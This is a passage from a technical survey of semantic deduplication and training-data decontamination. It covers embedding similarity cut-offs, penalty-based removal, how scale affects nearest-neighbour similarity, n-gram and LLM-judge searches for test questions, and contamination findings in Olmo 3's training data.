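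In *ManufactuBERT*, Armingaud and Besançon (2025) applied MinHash and then SemDeDup to 21 million web documents about manufacturing, with a similarity cut-off of 0.85. The two passes removed about 80% of the documents and cut training time by a third, but barely changed the model's performance. It averaged 82.6 on six tasks of finding technical terms in text, compared with 82.5 without deduplication.

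Tencent's pipeline for its Hunyuan models uses different cut-offs for different kinds of image, with the same embedding model for all of them. *SieveIVF* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes four collections of 10 million images each.

| Kind of image | Cut-off | Images with at least one neighbour above it |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 0.85 | 25% |
| Science and technology web pages | 0.90 | 33% |
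| Tables with questions | 0.93 | 70% |
| Scenes containing text | 0.93 | 9% |

Tencent's engineers set the similarity cut-off for each image category by inspecting samples. Tables and scenes have the same cut-off, but tables are almost eight times as likely to have a neighbour above it, and a quarter of tables have at least fifty such neighbours. Tables get similar image embeddings even when their numbers differ, so some of these neighbours may not be real duplicates. The pipeline can check candidates against the text in the images before grouping them.

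Hu and colleagues also give some idea of how much SemDeDup misses by searching only within one cluster. Their search visits clusters in order of distance and stops after eight consecutive clusters without a match. For three of the four collections, an image's ten closest matches were typically all in the first cluster. For tables, the search typically had to reach the fifth cluster to find all ten.

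### Penalties in place of a single cut-off

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) depart further from the original in *CuraWeb*. They built a two-trillion-token English corpus at Meituan, a Chinese technology company, from twelve years of web crawls. MinHash reduced 23.3 billion documents to 8.0 billion, but many repeats remained. Some were template pages, such as tax calculators that differ only in jurisdiction and rates. Single clusters of these pages contained hundreds of thousands of documents.

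A single similarity cut-off deletes a document after one close match. Li, Zhou and colleagues argue that this is too harsh on specialist texts, whose embeddings are close together because they share terminology. Their method works through each cluster in batches. Within a batch, it removes the later of any two documents whose similarity is above a strict cut-off. Each document it keeps then adds penalty points to the remaining documents in the cluster, with more points for higher similarity, and the method removes any document that reaches 10 points.

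To set the points, they had GPT-4o judge pairs in each band of similarity. The table gives the false positive rate, roughly the share of apparent duplicates that GPT-4o did not accept.

| Similarity | Penalty points | False positives, single match | False positives, penalty method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99–1.00 | 8 | 37.5% | 28.0% |
| 0.98–0.99 | 7 | 34.8% | 21.9% |
| 0.96–0.98 | 6 | 42.2% | 23.1% |
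| 0.95–0.96 | 5 | 54.5% | 29.7% |
| 0.94–0.95 | 4 | 65.8% | 35.5% |
| 0.92–0.94 | 3 | 71.6% | 34.5% |
| 0.90–0.92 | 2 | 85.0% | 44.4% |

For example, a document with one surviving neighbour at a similarity of 0.995 gets 8 points and stays. A second neighbour at 0.97 adds 6 points, and the method removes the document. At 0.93, it takes four neighbours to reach 10 points. The method therefore targets documents with several near-duplicates, which suits template pages, but a document with a single near-identical twin can survive unless both fall in the same batch. That does little harm in deduplication, but it would be a serious gap in a search for test questions, where missing even one equivalent matters.

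The single-match column matters more for evaluation. GPT-4o judged that more than a third of the pairs were not duplicates even above 0.99, and that more than half were not between 0.95 and 0.96. These rates come from one judge and one corpus, and MinHash had already removed the easy cases. They still show that a similarity of 0.95 can be weak evidence that an individual pair is a duplicate.

The semantic pass reduced the corpus from 8.0 to 6.4 billion documents. When Li, Zhou and colleagues skipped this pass, models trained on the resulting corpus scored lower, so the pass seems worthwhile despite its errors.

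### Why a cut-off does not carry over

One reason lies in the contrastive loss that developers use to train embedders. If we add the same constant b to every similarity, each exponential in the loss grows by the same factor:

$$\frac{e^{(s^++b)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(s_j+b)/\tau}}=\frac{e^{b/\tau}\,e^{s^+/\tau}}{e^{b/\tau}\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}=\frac{e^{s^+/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here s⁺ is the query's similarity to the related text, and the sum is over all the texts. The factor cancels, so the loss is unchanged. The loss depends only on the differences between similarities, so training does not determine their overall level.

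Suppose one embedder gives duplicates a similarity of 0.80, texts on the same topic 0.60 and unrelated texts 0.10. A second embedder ranks them in the same order but gives 0.95, 0.75 and 0.25. With a cut-off of 0.70, a pipeline using the first embedder deletes only duplicates, while one using the second also deletes texts that merely share a topic. The training temperature τ also affects the similarities, because a model trained with a higher temperature needs wider gaps between them to reach the same loss.

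Li, Zhou and colleagues saw the effect when they compared four embedders on pairs with similarities between 0.90 and 1.00. With jina-v3, more than 40% of the pairs in the high bands were false positives, which they attribute to the start of a document having too much influence. They chose EmbeddingGemma-300m, a small model from Google, because its error rate changed most steadily with similarity. It also separated duplicates from other pairs better than two Qwen3 embedders did.

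Abbas and colleagues deduplicated LAION-440M with embeddings from two different CLIP models, and the final accuracies were 66.90% and 66.96%. This looks like the opposite result because they reduced the dataset to 40% of its size both times, instead of using the same similarity cut-off. A target size carries over between embedders better than a similarity value does, but this doesn't help an evaluator, who has no target for how many test items should be new.

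A cut-off also doesn't carry over between datasets. Abbas and colleagues needed different values for LAION and C4, but they also changed the embedder. Tencent's four collections give clearer evidence because the embedder was the same for all of them.

### What semantic deduplication wrongly removes

If an embedder places some kinds of content closer together than others, a uniform cut-off deletes more of the closely placed kinds. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) examined this for images of people. They trained one CLIP model on the 375 million images of LAION-400M that were still available, and another on the half that SemDeDup kept. The two models' results on standard tests differed by less than half a percentage point.

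They then tested how well each model recognised 52 occupations and other roles in photographs. Deduplication widened the average gap in recognition between masculine- and feminine-presenting people from 10.4 to 11.3 points, and the gap for the worst role from 30.3 to 34.6. It also widened the average gap between people with lighter and darker skin, from 10.0 to 11.2 points, but slightly narrowed the gap for the worst role. The gaps between age groups shrank.

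To see the deletions directly, Slyman and colleagues ran SemDeDup on a smaller set of photographs with labels for the people in them. The share of people not labelled masculine fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, and the share outside the middle age group fell from 44.7% to 43.6%. These shifts were small but consistent across ten runs. Their alternative, FairDeDup, uses the same cut-off and differs only in which image it keeps from each group of duplicates, favouring the description of people least represented so far in that cluster. It recovered part of the lost share and reduced the worst gender gap to 29.8 points, though the average gap between young and middle-aged people rose.

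*CuraWeb* shows a larger shift by topic. During the semantic pass, the share of documents about science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) fell from 25.1% to 19.5%. Given the corpus sizes, the pass removed about 37% of STEM documents and about 13% of all others. Some of the removed STEM documents were surely real repeats, such as calculators and reference sheets, but nobody has counted how many weren't. A summary measure of the balance between 26 broad topics barely changed in the same step, so an engineer who monitored only that measure would have missed the shift. Later steps favoured informative documents and raised the STEM share to 33.6%.

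### Why similarity rises as a corpus grows

Even with one embedder and one kind of data, the effect of a fixed distance cut-off depends on the size of the corpus. A test item's nearest neighbour tends to be closer in a larger corpus because there are more candidates, so more test items have a neighbour within the cut-off.

Suppose that N documents are spread evenly through a space of d dimensions. The number within a small distance r of a given item is about cNr^d, where c is a constant, because the volume of a ball grows as r^d. The chance that no document lies within r is then about

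$$P(\text{nearest distance}>r)\approx e^{-cNr^d}$$

N and r appear only in the product Nr^d. If N grows by a factor of k, the same probabilities apply at distances smaller by a factor of k^(1/d). The typical distance to the nearest neighbour therefore shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d).

For embeddings of length 1, the squared straight-line distance between two points is 2 − 2cos, or twice the gap between their similarity and 1. The gap is therefore r²/2, and its expected value follows

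$$E[1-s_{\text{nearest}}]\approx A\,N^{-2/d}$$

where A doesn't depend on N.

If d = 20 and an item's nearest neighbour among 10,000 documents has a similarity of 0.70, the gap is 0.30. Growing the corpus to 100 million documents multiplies N by 10⁴ and the expected gap by 10^(−8/20), or about 0.40, so the new gap is about 0.12 and the similarity about 0.88. With a cut-off of 0.80, the item counts as new in the smaller corpus and as an overlap in the larger one, although neither its text nor the embedder has changed. The similarity reaches the cut-off at about 580,000 documents.

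The result depends heavily on d, the number of dimensions along which the texts actually vary. This is usually far smaller than the number of dimensions in the embedding. The table shows the result for other values of d.

| d | Gap at 10,000 documents | Gap at 100 million | Similarity at 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 128 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
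| 768 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

The best match among 100 million unrelated candidates would have a similarity of 0.88, as in the first row, so that value doesn't mean that the corpus contains anything equivalent to the item. To allow for this, an evaluator could take items known to be new, such as questions written after the corpus was complete, and measure their nearest-neighbour similarity in the same corpus. A value well above this baseline would be worth investigating.

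### Nearest neighbours among 192 million documents

In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) used EmbeddingGemma-300m to embed all 192 million documents of FineWeb-Edu-Dedup, a collection of educational web pages whose makers had already removed near-copies. They drew random samples of 10,000 to 100 million documents and found each document's nearest neighbour within its sample.

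The average gap followed a power law up to about a million documents, as the derivation predicts. Beyond about ten million it fell much faster, so large samples contained many more close neighbours than an even spread would produce. When the embeddings were cut from 768 numbers to as few as 128, neighbours became close at smaller sample sizes, which also fits the formula.

The fall is probably sharp because real documents aren't spread evenly, and some have a close equivalent somewhere in the collection. A random sample of 10,000 documents would include a given document's one equivalent about 0.005% of the time, compared with 5% for a sample of ten million and 52% for 100 million. A pilot study on a small sample would therefore miss nearly all such pairs, and extrapolating from it would underestimate their number in the full corpus.

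Kazdan and colleagues repeated the measurement on Recycling-the-Web, a collection of 44 million documents written by a language model. The results departed from the power law at a sample size about ten times smaller, and they conclude that synthetic text is less diverse in meaning. The comparison may overstate the difference because Recycling-the-Web is 4.4 times smaller than the other collection. If each document has a fixed number of equivalents, a sample of a given size will include those equivalents 4.4 times as often, which could explain part, but not all, of the tenfold difference. Both measurements also rely on a single embedder, which Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge doesn't spread texts evenly.

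### Duplicates from the trained model's side

The similarity of two documents' embeddings may not match how similarly the documents affect the model being trained. Kazdan and colleagues therefore define duplicates by their effect on that model. Training on a document produces a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that gives the direction in which to adjust the model. They call two documents effective duplicates for a model at a given point in its training if the cosine similarity of their gradients is at least 1 − ε, for a small chosen ε. Training on either document then adjusts the model in nearly the same direction.

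One study altered each of 1,000 documents from FineWeb-Edu-Dedup in several ways: translating it into Chinese, French and German, capitalising every other letter, deleting 5% of the words, or replacing 5% of the characters. For a range of models, the study compared the gradient of each original with that of each altered version, using pairs of unrelated English documents as a baseline.

In small and weak models, the gradients of an original and its altered version were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English documents, and sometimes less. The gradients mostly reflected language and capitalisation. In stronger models, the gradients of an original and its altered version were clearly more alike than those of unrelated documents. The same change occurred within a single training run, where early gradients were almost useless for telling a translation from an unrelated text. Larger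 models passed this stage after fewer steps.

Stronger models thus treat a translation more like a repeat. The experiment doesn't show that they treat it exactly like one, because a translation can stand out from unrelated text with a gradient similarity far below 1. The experiment also tests only versions of the same document, so we don't know whether the gradients of the binary-string and subarray exercises become more alike in the same way.

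Kazdan and colleagues turn the idea into a formula for how many independent documents a training set is worth. Suppose that it has n documents expressing K different meanings equally often, and that two versions of one meaning have gradients with an average similarity of ρ, once the part common to all documents is removed. The effective number of documents is then

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+\rho\,(n-1)/K}$$

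If ten million documents contain one million meanings, they are equivalent to 5 million independent documents for a weak model with ρ = 0.1, but only about 1.7 million for a stronger model with ρ = 0.5.

They then trained models with 34 to 344 million parameters on random draws from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. With a small pool, the smallest models performed about as expected, but larger ones fell increasingly far behind models trained on fresh data. Testing a dataset only on small models would not have revealed the problem.

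Kazdan and colleagues used exact repeats in these runs as a stand-in for semantic ones, because they could not afford to train models large enough to recognise semantic repeats. They describe the substitution as a worst case. It also leaves the central claim partly untested, because exact copies can affect a model that doesn't recognise meaning, and the larger models were trained on more documents from each pool and therefore on more copies. The runs show that repetition does more harm at larger scale, but not that differently worded equivalents do the same harm.

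The pool size can be estimated from embeddings alone. Suppose the nearest-neighbour similarity in a sample of 100,000 documents averages 0.76, fresh data would average 0.70, and repeats have a similarity of 1. The share of documents with a repeat in the sample is then (0.76 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70), or 20%, and dividing the sample size by −ln(1 − 0.20) gives a pool of about 450,000. In the controlled runs, loss predictions based on such estimates were off by 0.90% on average, compared with 0.77% for predictions based on the true pool size. For reworded equivalents, the method requires first measuring their typical similarity. If it is 0.90 instead of 1, the same measurements imply a pool of only 280,000.

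Whether a test item is new depends on the item, the corpus, the embedder and the model. A nearest-neighbour similarity means little unless it is reported with the corpus size and the name of the embedder. The similarity value of 0.90 that Mou and colleagues used to compare a guardrail's training and test sets would need to be justified again for a corpus of billions of documents. The model's effect is harder to report because the similarity score doesn't include it. Training on a French version of a test question may give a small model almost no help with the English version but affect a larger model much more like a copy would, even though the embedder gives the pair the same score in both cases. Evaluators who find a benchmark clean for one model therefore can't assume it is clean for a stronger model trained on the same data.

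## Searching training data for test questions

Missing a single equivalent item matters more in decontamination than in deduplication, so the search has to be more sensitive. Developers use three search methods. The oldest looks for strings of words shared by the test items and the training data. Another embeds both and deletes every training item whose similarity to a test item is above a cut-off. The most thorough uses embeddings only to list candidates, then asks a language model (an LLM judge) whether each one is equivalent to a test item.

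### Matching strings of words

An n-gram search breaks each test item into overlapping runs of n words and stores them in an index. It then checks every n-word run in the training data against the index and scores each document by the share of a test item's runs that the document contains.

The MBPP exercise on binary strings has 25 words, which form 18 runs of eight consecutive words. Changing "sub-string" to "subsequence" leaves 12 of these runs (67%) intact. A filter that deletes documents containing at least half of an item's runs would delete this harmless variant. It would keep the subarray exercise, which teaches the solution but shares none of the 18 runs. Shorter runs wouldn't help, because the longest phrase the two exercises share is "write a function".

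Most laboratories that disclose their method use some version of this search. The table lists examples from the survey by Spiesberger and colleagues, which includes no releases after 2025, and adds two models from late 2026.

| Model | Disclosed method |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Runs of 13 |
| GPT-4 | Shared substrings |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Runs of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Exact copies, shared substrings and runs of 20 |
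| Gemini 2.5 | N-grams and an unspecified check on meaning |
| K2-Horizon | Runs of 8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | N-grams, embeddings and an LLM judge |

Some developers have refined the scoring. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones, so stock phrases add little to the score. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, does the same and uses runs of eight tokens instead of its tool's default of five. The developers acknowledge that their search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

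String search can also match questions that are different. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) gives an example in which two different abstract algebra questions match only because they share the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

String searches can also miss near-copies. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a model after pretraining, takes about 20 evenly spaced eight-word phrases from each test item and deletes any training sample that contains at least half of them. A separate, exhaustive n-gram search found 26 contaminated pairs, and the developers confirmed 42 more by manually reviewing candidates from an embedding search. Most of the 68 pairs were verbatim or lightly reformatted problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, so the exhaustive search missed some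 cases that a human reader would have recognised at once.

### Deleting everything above a cut-off

An embedding cut-off can catch reworded test questions, but it also deletes texts that are merely of the same kind. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes a post-training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, tried matching by full strings, n-grams and embeddings, and chose n-grams of eight words. It found that embeddings made it hard to tell real paraphrases from texts that only generally resembled the test items. N-grams also caught cases worth removing, such as a mathematics problem with only the numbers changed.

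Other teams do use cut-offs, usually alongside string matching. *Optimsyn* (2026) applies a similarity cut-off of 0.85 and also searches for shared runs of five words. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a cybersecurity model, keeps candidates with a similarity between 0.75 and 0.95, on the assumption that exact matching has already caught anything closer. Both steps would miss a reworded question with a similarity of 0.96 and no shared run of eight words.

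*Tulu 3* gives no error rates for its embedding search, but a later audit measured them on similar data. Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, compared eight removal rules on sixteen sets of mathematics problems (1.67 million items in all) and six benchmarks. Two reviewers labelled 594 candidate pairs without seeing the similarity scores, and a third review settled their disagreements. Xin split the pairs into a calibration group, used to choose a cut-off, and a held-out group, which came from three other training sets and different test questions.

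In the table, precision is the share of flagged pairs that the reviewers accepted as contamination. Recall is the share of the accepted pairs that the rule flagged. Each cosine rule also flags every pair that the string rule flags.

| Rule | Precision, calibration | Precision, held-out | Recall, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| String overlap | 18% | 70% | 30% |
| Cosine of at least 0.80 | 5% | 16% | 99% |
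| Cosine of at least 0.90 | 22% | 67% | 88% |
| Cosine of at least 0.95 | 21% | 82% | 63% |
| LLM judge on candidates | 95% | 98% | 98% |

Before looking at any labels, Xin had set a stricter target of 90% precision on the calibration group, counting uncertain pairs as errors. None of the five cut-offs from 0.80 to 0.98 came close to this target. The judge-based rule also missed it, with 81% precision on the calibration group, but reached 94% on the held-out group.

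The string rule causes part of the cosine rules' low precision, so it helps to look only at the pairs that the embeddings added. Based on calculations from Xin's weighted counts, a cut-off of 0.95 added about 31 real matches and 63 false ones in the calibration group, and about 139 real matches and 5 false ones in the held-out group. Both groups contained only mathematics problems, and the embedder was the same. The held-out figures rest on 146 reviewed pairs, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the difference is large enough to confirm that cut-offs don't carry over between datasets.

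Xin also checked whole training items, since an item wrongly matched to one test question may really match another. Of 80 items with at least one candidate match, the 0.80 cut-off removed 59, and the reviewers found that 52 of these matched no test question. The reviewers did not count a problem with the same template but different numbers as contamination, whereas *Tulu 3* aimed to remove such problems. Under the *Tulu 3* definition, some of the 52 removals would be correct.

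These errors do little harm to a developer, because the 0.80 cut-off deleted only 16,067 of the 1.67 million items, or just under 1%. The judge-based rule deleted 1,314. The errors matter more to an evaluator who uses the same cut-off to report a benchmark's contamination, because most of the reported overlap would be false.

### Listing candidates for a judge

Yang and colleagues proposed the two-stage search in 2023. For each test item, it retrieves the k training items with the highest embedding similarity. A strong language model, originally GPT-4, then checks whether each retrieved item is a rewording of the test item. The embedding search leaves few enough pairs for the model to check, and the model's classification replaces a similarity cut-off.

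They first showed that rewordings matter by having a language model rewrite the test questions of three benchmarks, keeping only the versions that a string search could not detect, and training models on them.

| Benchmark | Model | Before | After training on reworded questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | Llama 2 13B | 54.8 | 85.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Llama 2 13B | 28.7 | 95.3 |
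| HumanEval (Python) | CodeLlama 13B | 36.0 | 81.1 |

Training on a Chinese version of MMLU also raised the English score, to 80.9, while training on C versions of the HumanEval solutions raised the Python score only to 48.2. These are close to worst cases, because the models trained on a version of every test question, and on MMLU they did so sixteen times. Ordinary training data contains fewer versions of test questions, mixed with far more unrelated text.

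Yang and colleagues then searched real datasets and found equivalents of 8% to 18% of HumanEval's problems in widely used pretraining data, and of 12.8% in CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. CodeAlpaca's makers had not set out to copy the benchmark, so a model that generates training data can evidently reproduce test questions by accident.

Unlike most developers, Nvidia now uses this design for its own models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a four-step search of the post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks.

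1. Reduce each training sample to its problem statement and strip out recurring template text.
2. Compare it with every test question, both by shared runs of 8 and 13 words and by the highest cosine similarity between any two short passages. Keep the 20 best candidates for each question by combined score, plus the top two on each measure.
3. Send a pair to the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, if the cosine similarity is at least 0.75 or the sample contains at least half of the question's runs. The judge labels the pair and rates from 0 to 4 how unfair an advantage the sample would give.
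4. Delete the sample if the judge gives it a contaminating label and a rating of 3 or 4.

The labels that count as contamination include "method leakage", where the same method solves both problems and only surface details or numbers differ. Nvidia's definition is therefore broader than Xin's and would cover the subarray exercise if the candidate search found it.

The search removed 20,671 samples, about 0.09% of the data. They matched 1,808 test questions, or 6% of the total, including a quarter of MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of those problems appeared in Chinese, rewritten to ask for a quantity derived from the original answer. Only about 3% of the pairs that reached the judge were severe enough to remove, so a rule that deleted every candidate would usually have been wrong.

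No one knows how many samples in real data are contaminated, so Nvidia's engineers tested the pipeline on contamination they created by altering questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Terminal-Bench, string overlap alone found 26% of the altered questions, a cosine cut-off of 0.85 found 61%, and the judge found 87.5%. The next table gives the share found by at least one of the three methods.

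| Change to the question | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| None (verbatim copy) | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrase | 97.2% | 93.2% |
| Translation | 94.7% | 79.4% |
| Rewriting in more general terms | 73.6% | 65.0% |

Of the changes in the table, rewrites in more general terms had the lowest recall. These rewrites are the closest to a problem with the same solution but a different statement. Recall was lower still, at 67% and 55%, when the engineers deleted words from the questions. Some altered questions had changed so much that they no longer identified the original, so the true recall may be somewhat higher.

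The judge wrongly flagged only one of 12,763 unaltered questions from other benchmarks, but those questions were easier to reject than the near misses in Xin's data, which often shared a template with a test question.

The judge receives at most about two dozen candidates per question, so if a question has a hundred equivalents in the training data, most of them might remain after one pass. The pipeline also misses equivalents that fall below the 0.75 threshold and share few exact runs of text with the question.

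### Why the judge cannot read everything

Even a judge with unlimited time would need a short list of candidates. Nearly every pair of test question and training text is unrelated, so a small error rate would produce a huge number of false matches.

Spiesberger and colleagues trained a judge for MBPP and tested it on 560 pairs. It recognised 125 of the 140 duplicates (89%) and wrongly accepted 3 of the 420 other pairs (0.7%). Its precision in this test was therefore 98% (125 of 128 accepted pairs).

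If the judge instead checked 350 million training texts, roughly the number searched for each test item, and 100 of them were duplicates, it would find about 89 of the duplicates. It would also wrongly accept 0.7% of the other texts, or about 2.5 million. Only about one in 28,000 accepted texts would be a duplicate.

If r is the judge's recall, f its false-positive rate and p the share of pairs that are duplicates, the precision is

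$$\text{precision}=\frac{rp}{rp+f(1-p)}$$

The table keeps r and f fixed and changes only p.

| Share of pairs that are duplicates | Precision |
|---|---|
| 25%, as in the test | 98% |
| 1% | 56% |
| 0.1% | 11% |
| 0.00003%, or 100 in 350 million | 0.004% |

The 0.7% probably overstates how often the judge would err on random texts, since most random texts have nothing to do with programming. But even if the judge accepted only one unrelated text in a million, it would produce 350 false matches alongside the 89 real ones. At the rate Nvidia measured, one in 12,763, it would produce about 27,000.

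An embedding search helps by raising p before the judge starts. If the search put all 100 duplicates among 500 candidates, the same judge would accept about 89 duplicates and 3 other texts. This only works if the duplicates rank near the top of the list. The weak retrieval scores on LeetCode and AoPS problems suggest that many duplicates won't if they share a method but few words.

### A search of Olmo 3's training data

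Spiesberger and colleagues carried out the largest published search of this kind. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish its training data. For most other models, outsiders have to examine the model instead of the corpus.

The researchers embedded 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data, sampled to preserve the mix of sources. They also embedded all of the data from three later stages, which were supervised fine-tuning (the model imitates example answers), preference training (it learns which of two answers is better) and reinforcement learning (it earns rewards for correct answers). They compared the embeddings with four benchmarks.

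For MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries with two suspects each, the highest similarities were around 0.40. The researchers read the closest matches and found no duplicates.

ZebraLogic, a set of 1,000 logic grid puzzles, gave the opposite result. At least 49.5% of the puzzles had an exact copy in the reinforcement-learning data, and the share was 70% or more for grids of 4 × 4 and larger. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during reinforcement learning, and Spiesberger and colleagues attribute this rise to training on the puzzles themselves. The copies may well have contributed, but the score had already risen by more than ten points in the previous stage, where they found no duplicates.

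For MBPP and CodeForces, the researchers took the 100 closest matches to each test item from each of the five datasets. Gemini 3 Flash labelled a sample of the pairs, and the researchers trained smaller models on those labels to label the rest. They found at least one semantic duplicate for each of the 257 MBPP tasks and for 77.5% of the 468 CodeForces problems. When they looked only at the single closest match, the shares fell to 90% and 28%.

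In over half of the pairs classified by form, the two texts had different problem statements but used the same algorithm. In another 22.6% of the MBPP pairs and 8.0% of the CodeForces pairs, the training problem was strictly more general than the test problem. In one CodeForces test problem, the solver must find how many triangular pieces someone can cut from a cake using certain corners. The training data contained the harder version, in which the solver may also choose extra corners. Setting the number of extra corners to zero gives the test problem.

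Another 15.3% of the CodeForces pairs were nearly verbatim, compared with 2.2% for MBPP. Like the AIME problems in *Rufus-Air*, these pairs show that string filters can miss texts very close to the original.

### Duplicate rate and cosine similarity

The study also used 128,408 judged pairs to measure how the chance that a pair is a duplicate changes with similarity. That number is almost exactly 257 tasks times 500 matches, so the results probably describe MBPP.

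| Cosine similarity | Share of pairs judged duplicates |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.35 | Under 1% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | Rises steeply |
| Above 0.8 | 60% to 85% |

Similarity clearly helps identify duplicates here, and Spiesberger and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.6 as a practical cut-off. But between 15% and 40% of the pairs above 0.8 were not duplicates, and many duplicates were well below that level. A pipeline that applied a cut-off of 0.85 to these embeddings would flag some non-duplicates and miss many duplicates.

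The curve applies to one embedder, and only to pairs that already ranked near the top for their test item. The researchers drew all their candidates for each item from the top 0.1% by similarity, or about 350,000 of the 350 million texts, and the judge read at most a few hundred of them. The other 99.9% could contain duplicates that the embedder placed far from the test item. If only one in 100,000 of those texts were a duplicate, the study would have missed about 3,500 per test item. Reading a random sample wouldn't show how many there are, because at a rate that low the judge's false matches would far outnumber the real ones.

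For this reason, the researchers describe their figures as probable underestimates. They also searched only 1% of the pretraining data, and the full corpus must contain more duplicates. However, the figures could be too high for reasons that depend on the judge.

### Errors in the duplicate counts

Spiesberger and colleagues compared Gemini's labels with their own on small sets of pairs and concluded that Gemini's mistakes mostly lower the count. For CodeForces, Gemini missed 30% of the pairs in which the test problem was a special case of the training problem. It wrongly accepted 4% of the pairs in which the training problem covered only part of the test problem, and none of the unrelated pairs. For MBPP, it missed 16.5% of the special-case pairs and wrongly accepted 4.5% of the unrelated pairs.

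This is reassuring for the total number of duplicates, but less so for the share of test items with at least one, because a single false match is enough to count an item. The smaller model that judged CodeForces pairs wrongly accepted 3 of 384 in testing, or 0.8%. If a problem had no duplicates at all and the model judged 100 candidates for it, the chance of at least one false match would be

$$1-(1-0.0078)^{100}\approx 54\%$$

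With 500 candidates, it would be 98%.

The true effect must be smaller than this. After a language model rechecked selected matches, 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs remained out of as many as 234,000 candidates, or 0.5%. An error rate of 0.8% alone would have produced about 1,800, so either the recheck removed many false matches or the judge made fewer of them on these candidates than in testing. False matches still accumulate as the search goes deeper, so some of the rise from 28% to 77.5% may come from the judge's errors. The 28% is more reliable because, with so few candidates per problem, false matches could add only a few percentage points. The MBPP result is also fairly reliable, since 90% of its tasks had a duplicate at the top of the list.

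The final check also used a looser definition than the rest of the study. A training problem qualified if it gave significant algorithmic insight into a major part of the test problem, even if it didn't teach the whole solution. The 77.5% is therefore best read as the share of CodeForces problems for which the training data contains substantial help.

### Training on duplicates and on close neighbours

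To see whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on versions of half of a benchmark's items and tested it on both halves. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers used for this training. For comparison, they also trained Olmo 3 on non-duplicate texts with high cosine similarity to the benchmark.

For MuSR, they made semantic duplicates by generating a new story from the same underlying logic, sometimes after changing details that don't affect the answer. For ZebraLogic, they reworded the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced one category with another, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and wrote new Python solutions.

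The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Seen" items had duplicates in the training set. A range covers accuracies across several versions of the same kind of training data.

| Training data | MuSR seen | MuSR unseen | ZebraLogic seen | ZebraLogic unseen | MBPP seen | MBPP unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole benchmark) | 66.0 | 66.0 | 36.9 | 36.9 | 46.4 | 46.4 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 |
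| Semantic duplicates | 86–88 | 86–88 | 28–39 | 28–37 | 55.1 | 53.6 |
| Close neighbours (whole benchmark) | 65–69 | 65–69 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 48.8 | 48.8 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised MuSR scores by about 20 points, as much as training on exact copies did, and the gain was just as large on mysteries the model had not trained on. On MBPP, semantic duplicates raised the score on unseen problems by 7 points, more than exact copies did. On ZebraLogic, they gave no clear gain, and the version that combined all three changes lowered the score by more than 8 points.

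Close neighbours gave no clear gain on any benchmark, which is direct evidence that text can be similar to a test item in embedding space without being useful to the model. The evidence is weakest for MuSR, because even the closest neighbours of its items in Olmo 3's training data weren't very close, with similarities no higher than about 0.40.

Of the three benchmarks, only MuSR had no known duplicates in the data Olmo 3 had trained on before fine-tuning. The model had trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic and on duplicates of every MBPP task, so its scores on those two benchmarks partly reflected contamination even before fine-tuning. The MBPP results are also noisy. For two models that should have done equally well on both halves of the benchmark, scores on the halves differed by about 6 points, almost as much as the gain on unseen items.

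Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it appears on unseen items in the same benchmark but not on other tests of the same ability. They paired each benchmark with a control.

| Benchmark | Control benchmark | Control score before | After semantic duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | TrueDetective | 28.3 | 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | ARC-Challenge | 50.1 | 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | HumanEval | 55.3 | 67.0 |

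TrueDetective also consists of detective stories, and the score on it barely changed, which is consistent with a shallow gain on MuSR. But the title of the paper that introduced TrueDetective describes it as undoable for GPT-3 and challenging for GPT-4, so a model with seven billion parameters might fail to improve on it even if its reasoning about mysteries had improved. ARC-Challenge is not a useful check on ZebraLogic, because school science questions have little in common with logic grids and there was no gain on ZebraLogic to explain.

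HumanEval is the closest match to MBPP, since both ask for short Python functions. The HumanEval score rose by almost 12 points, more than the score on unseen MBPP tasks. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that their varied, well-commented solutions taught the model something more general. If so, the MBPP gain wasn't shallow in their sense, and their case for shallow generalization rests mainly on MuSR.

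### How much contamination is realistic

Real training data isn't all duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a diluted mix. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of 125 MuSR mysteries, four for each mystery. They trained three models on this mix and on a clean one. The table shows accuracy after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Seen, clean mix | Seen, contaminated mix | Unseen, clean mix | Unseen, contaminated mix |
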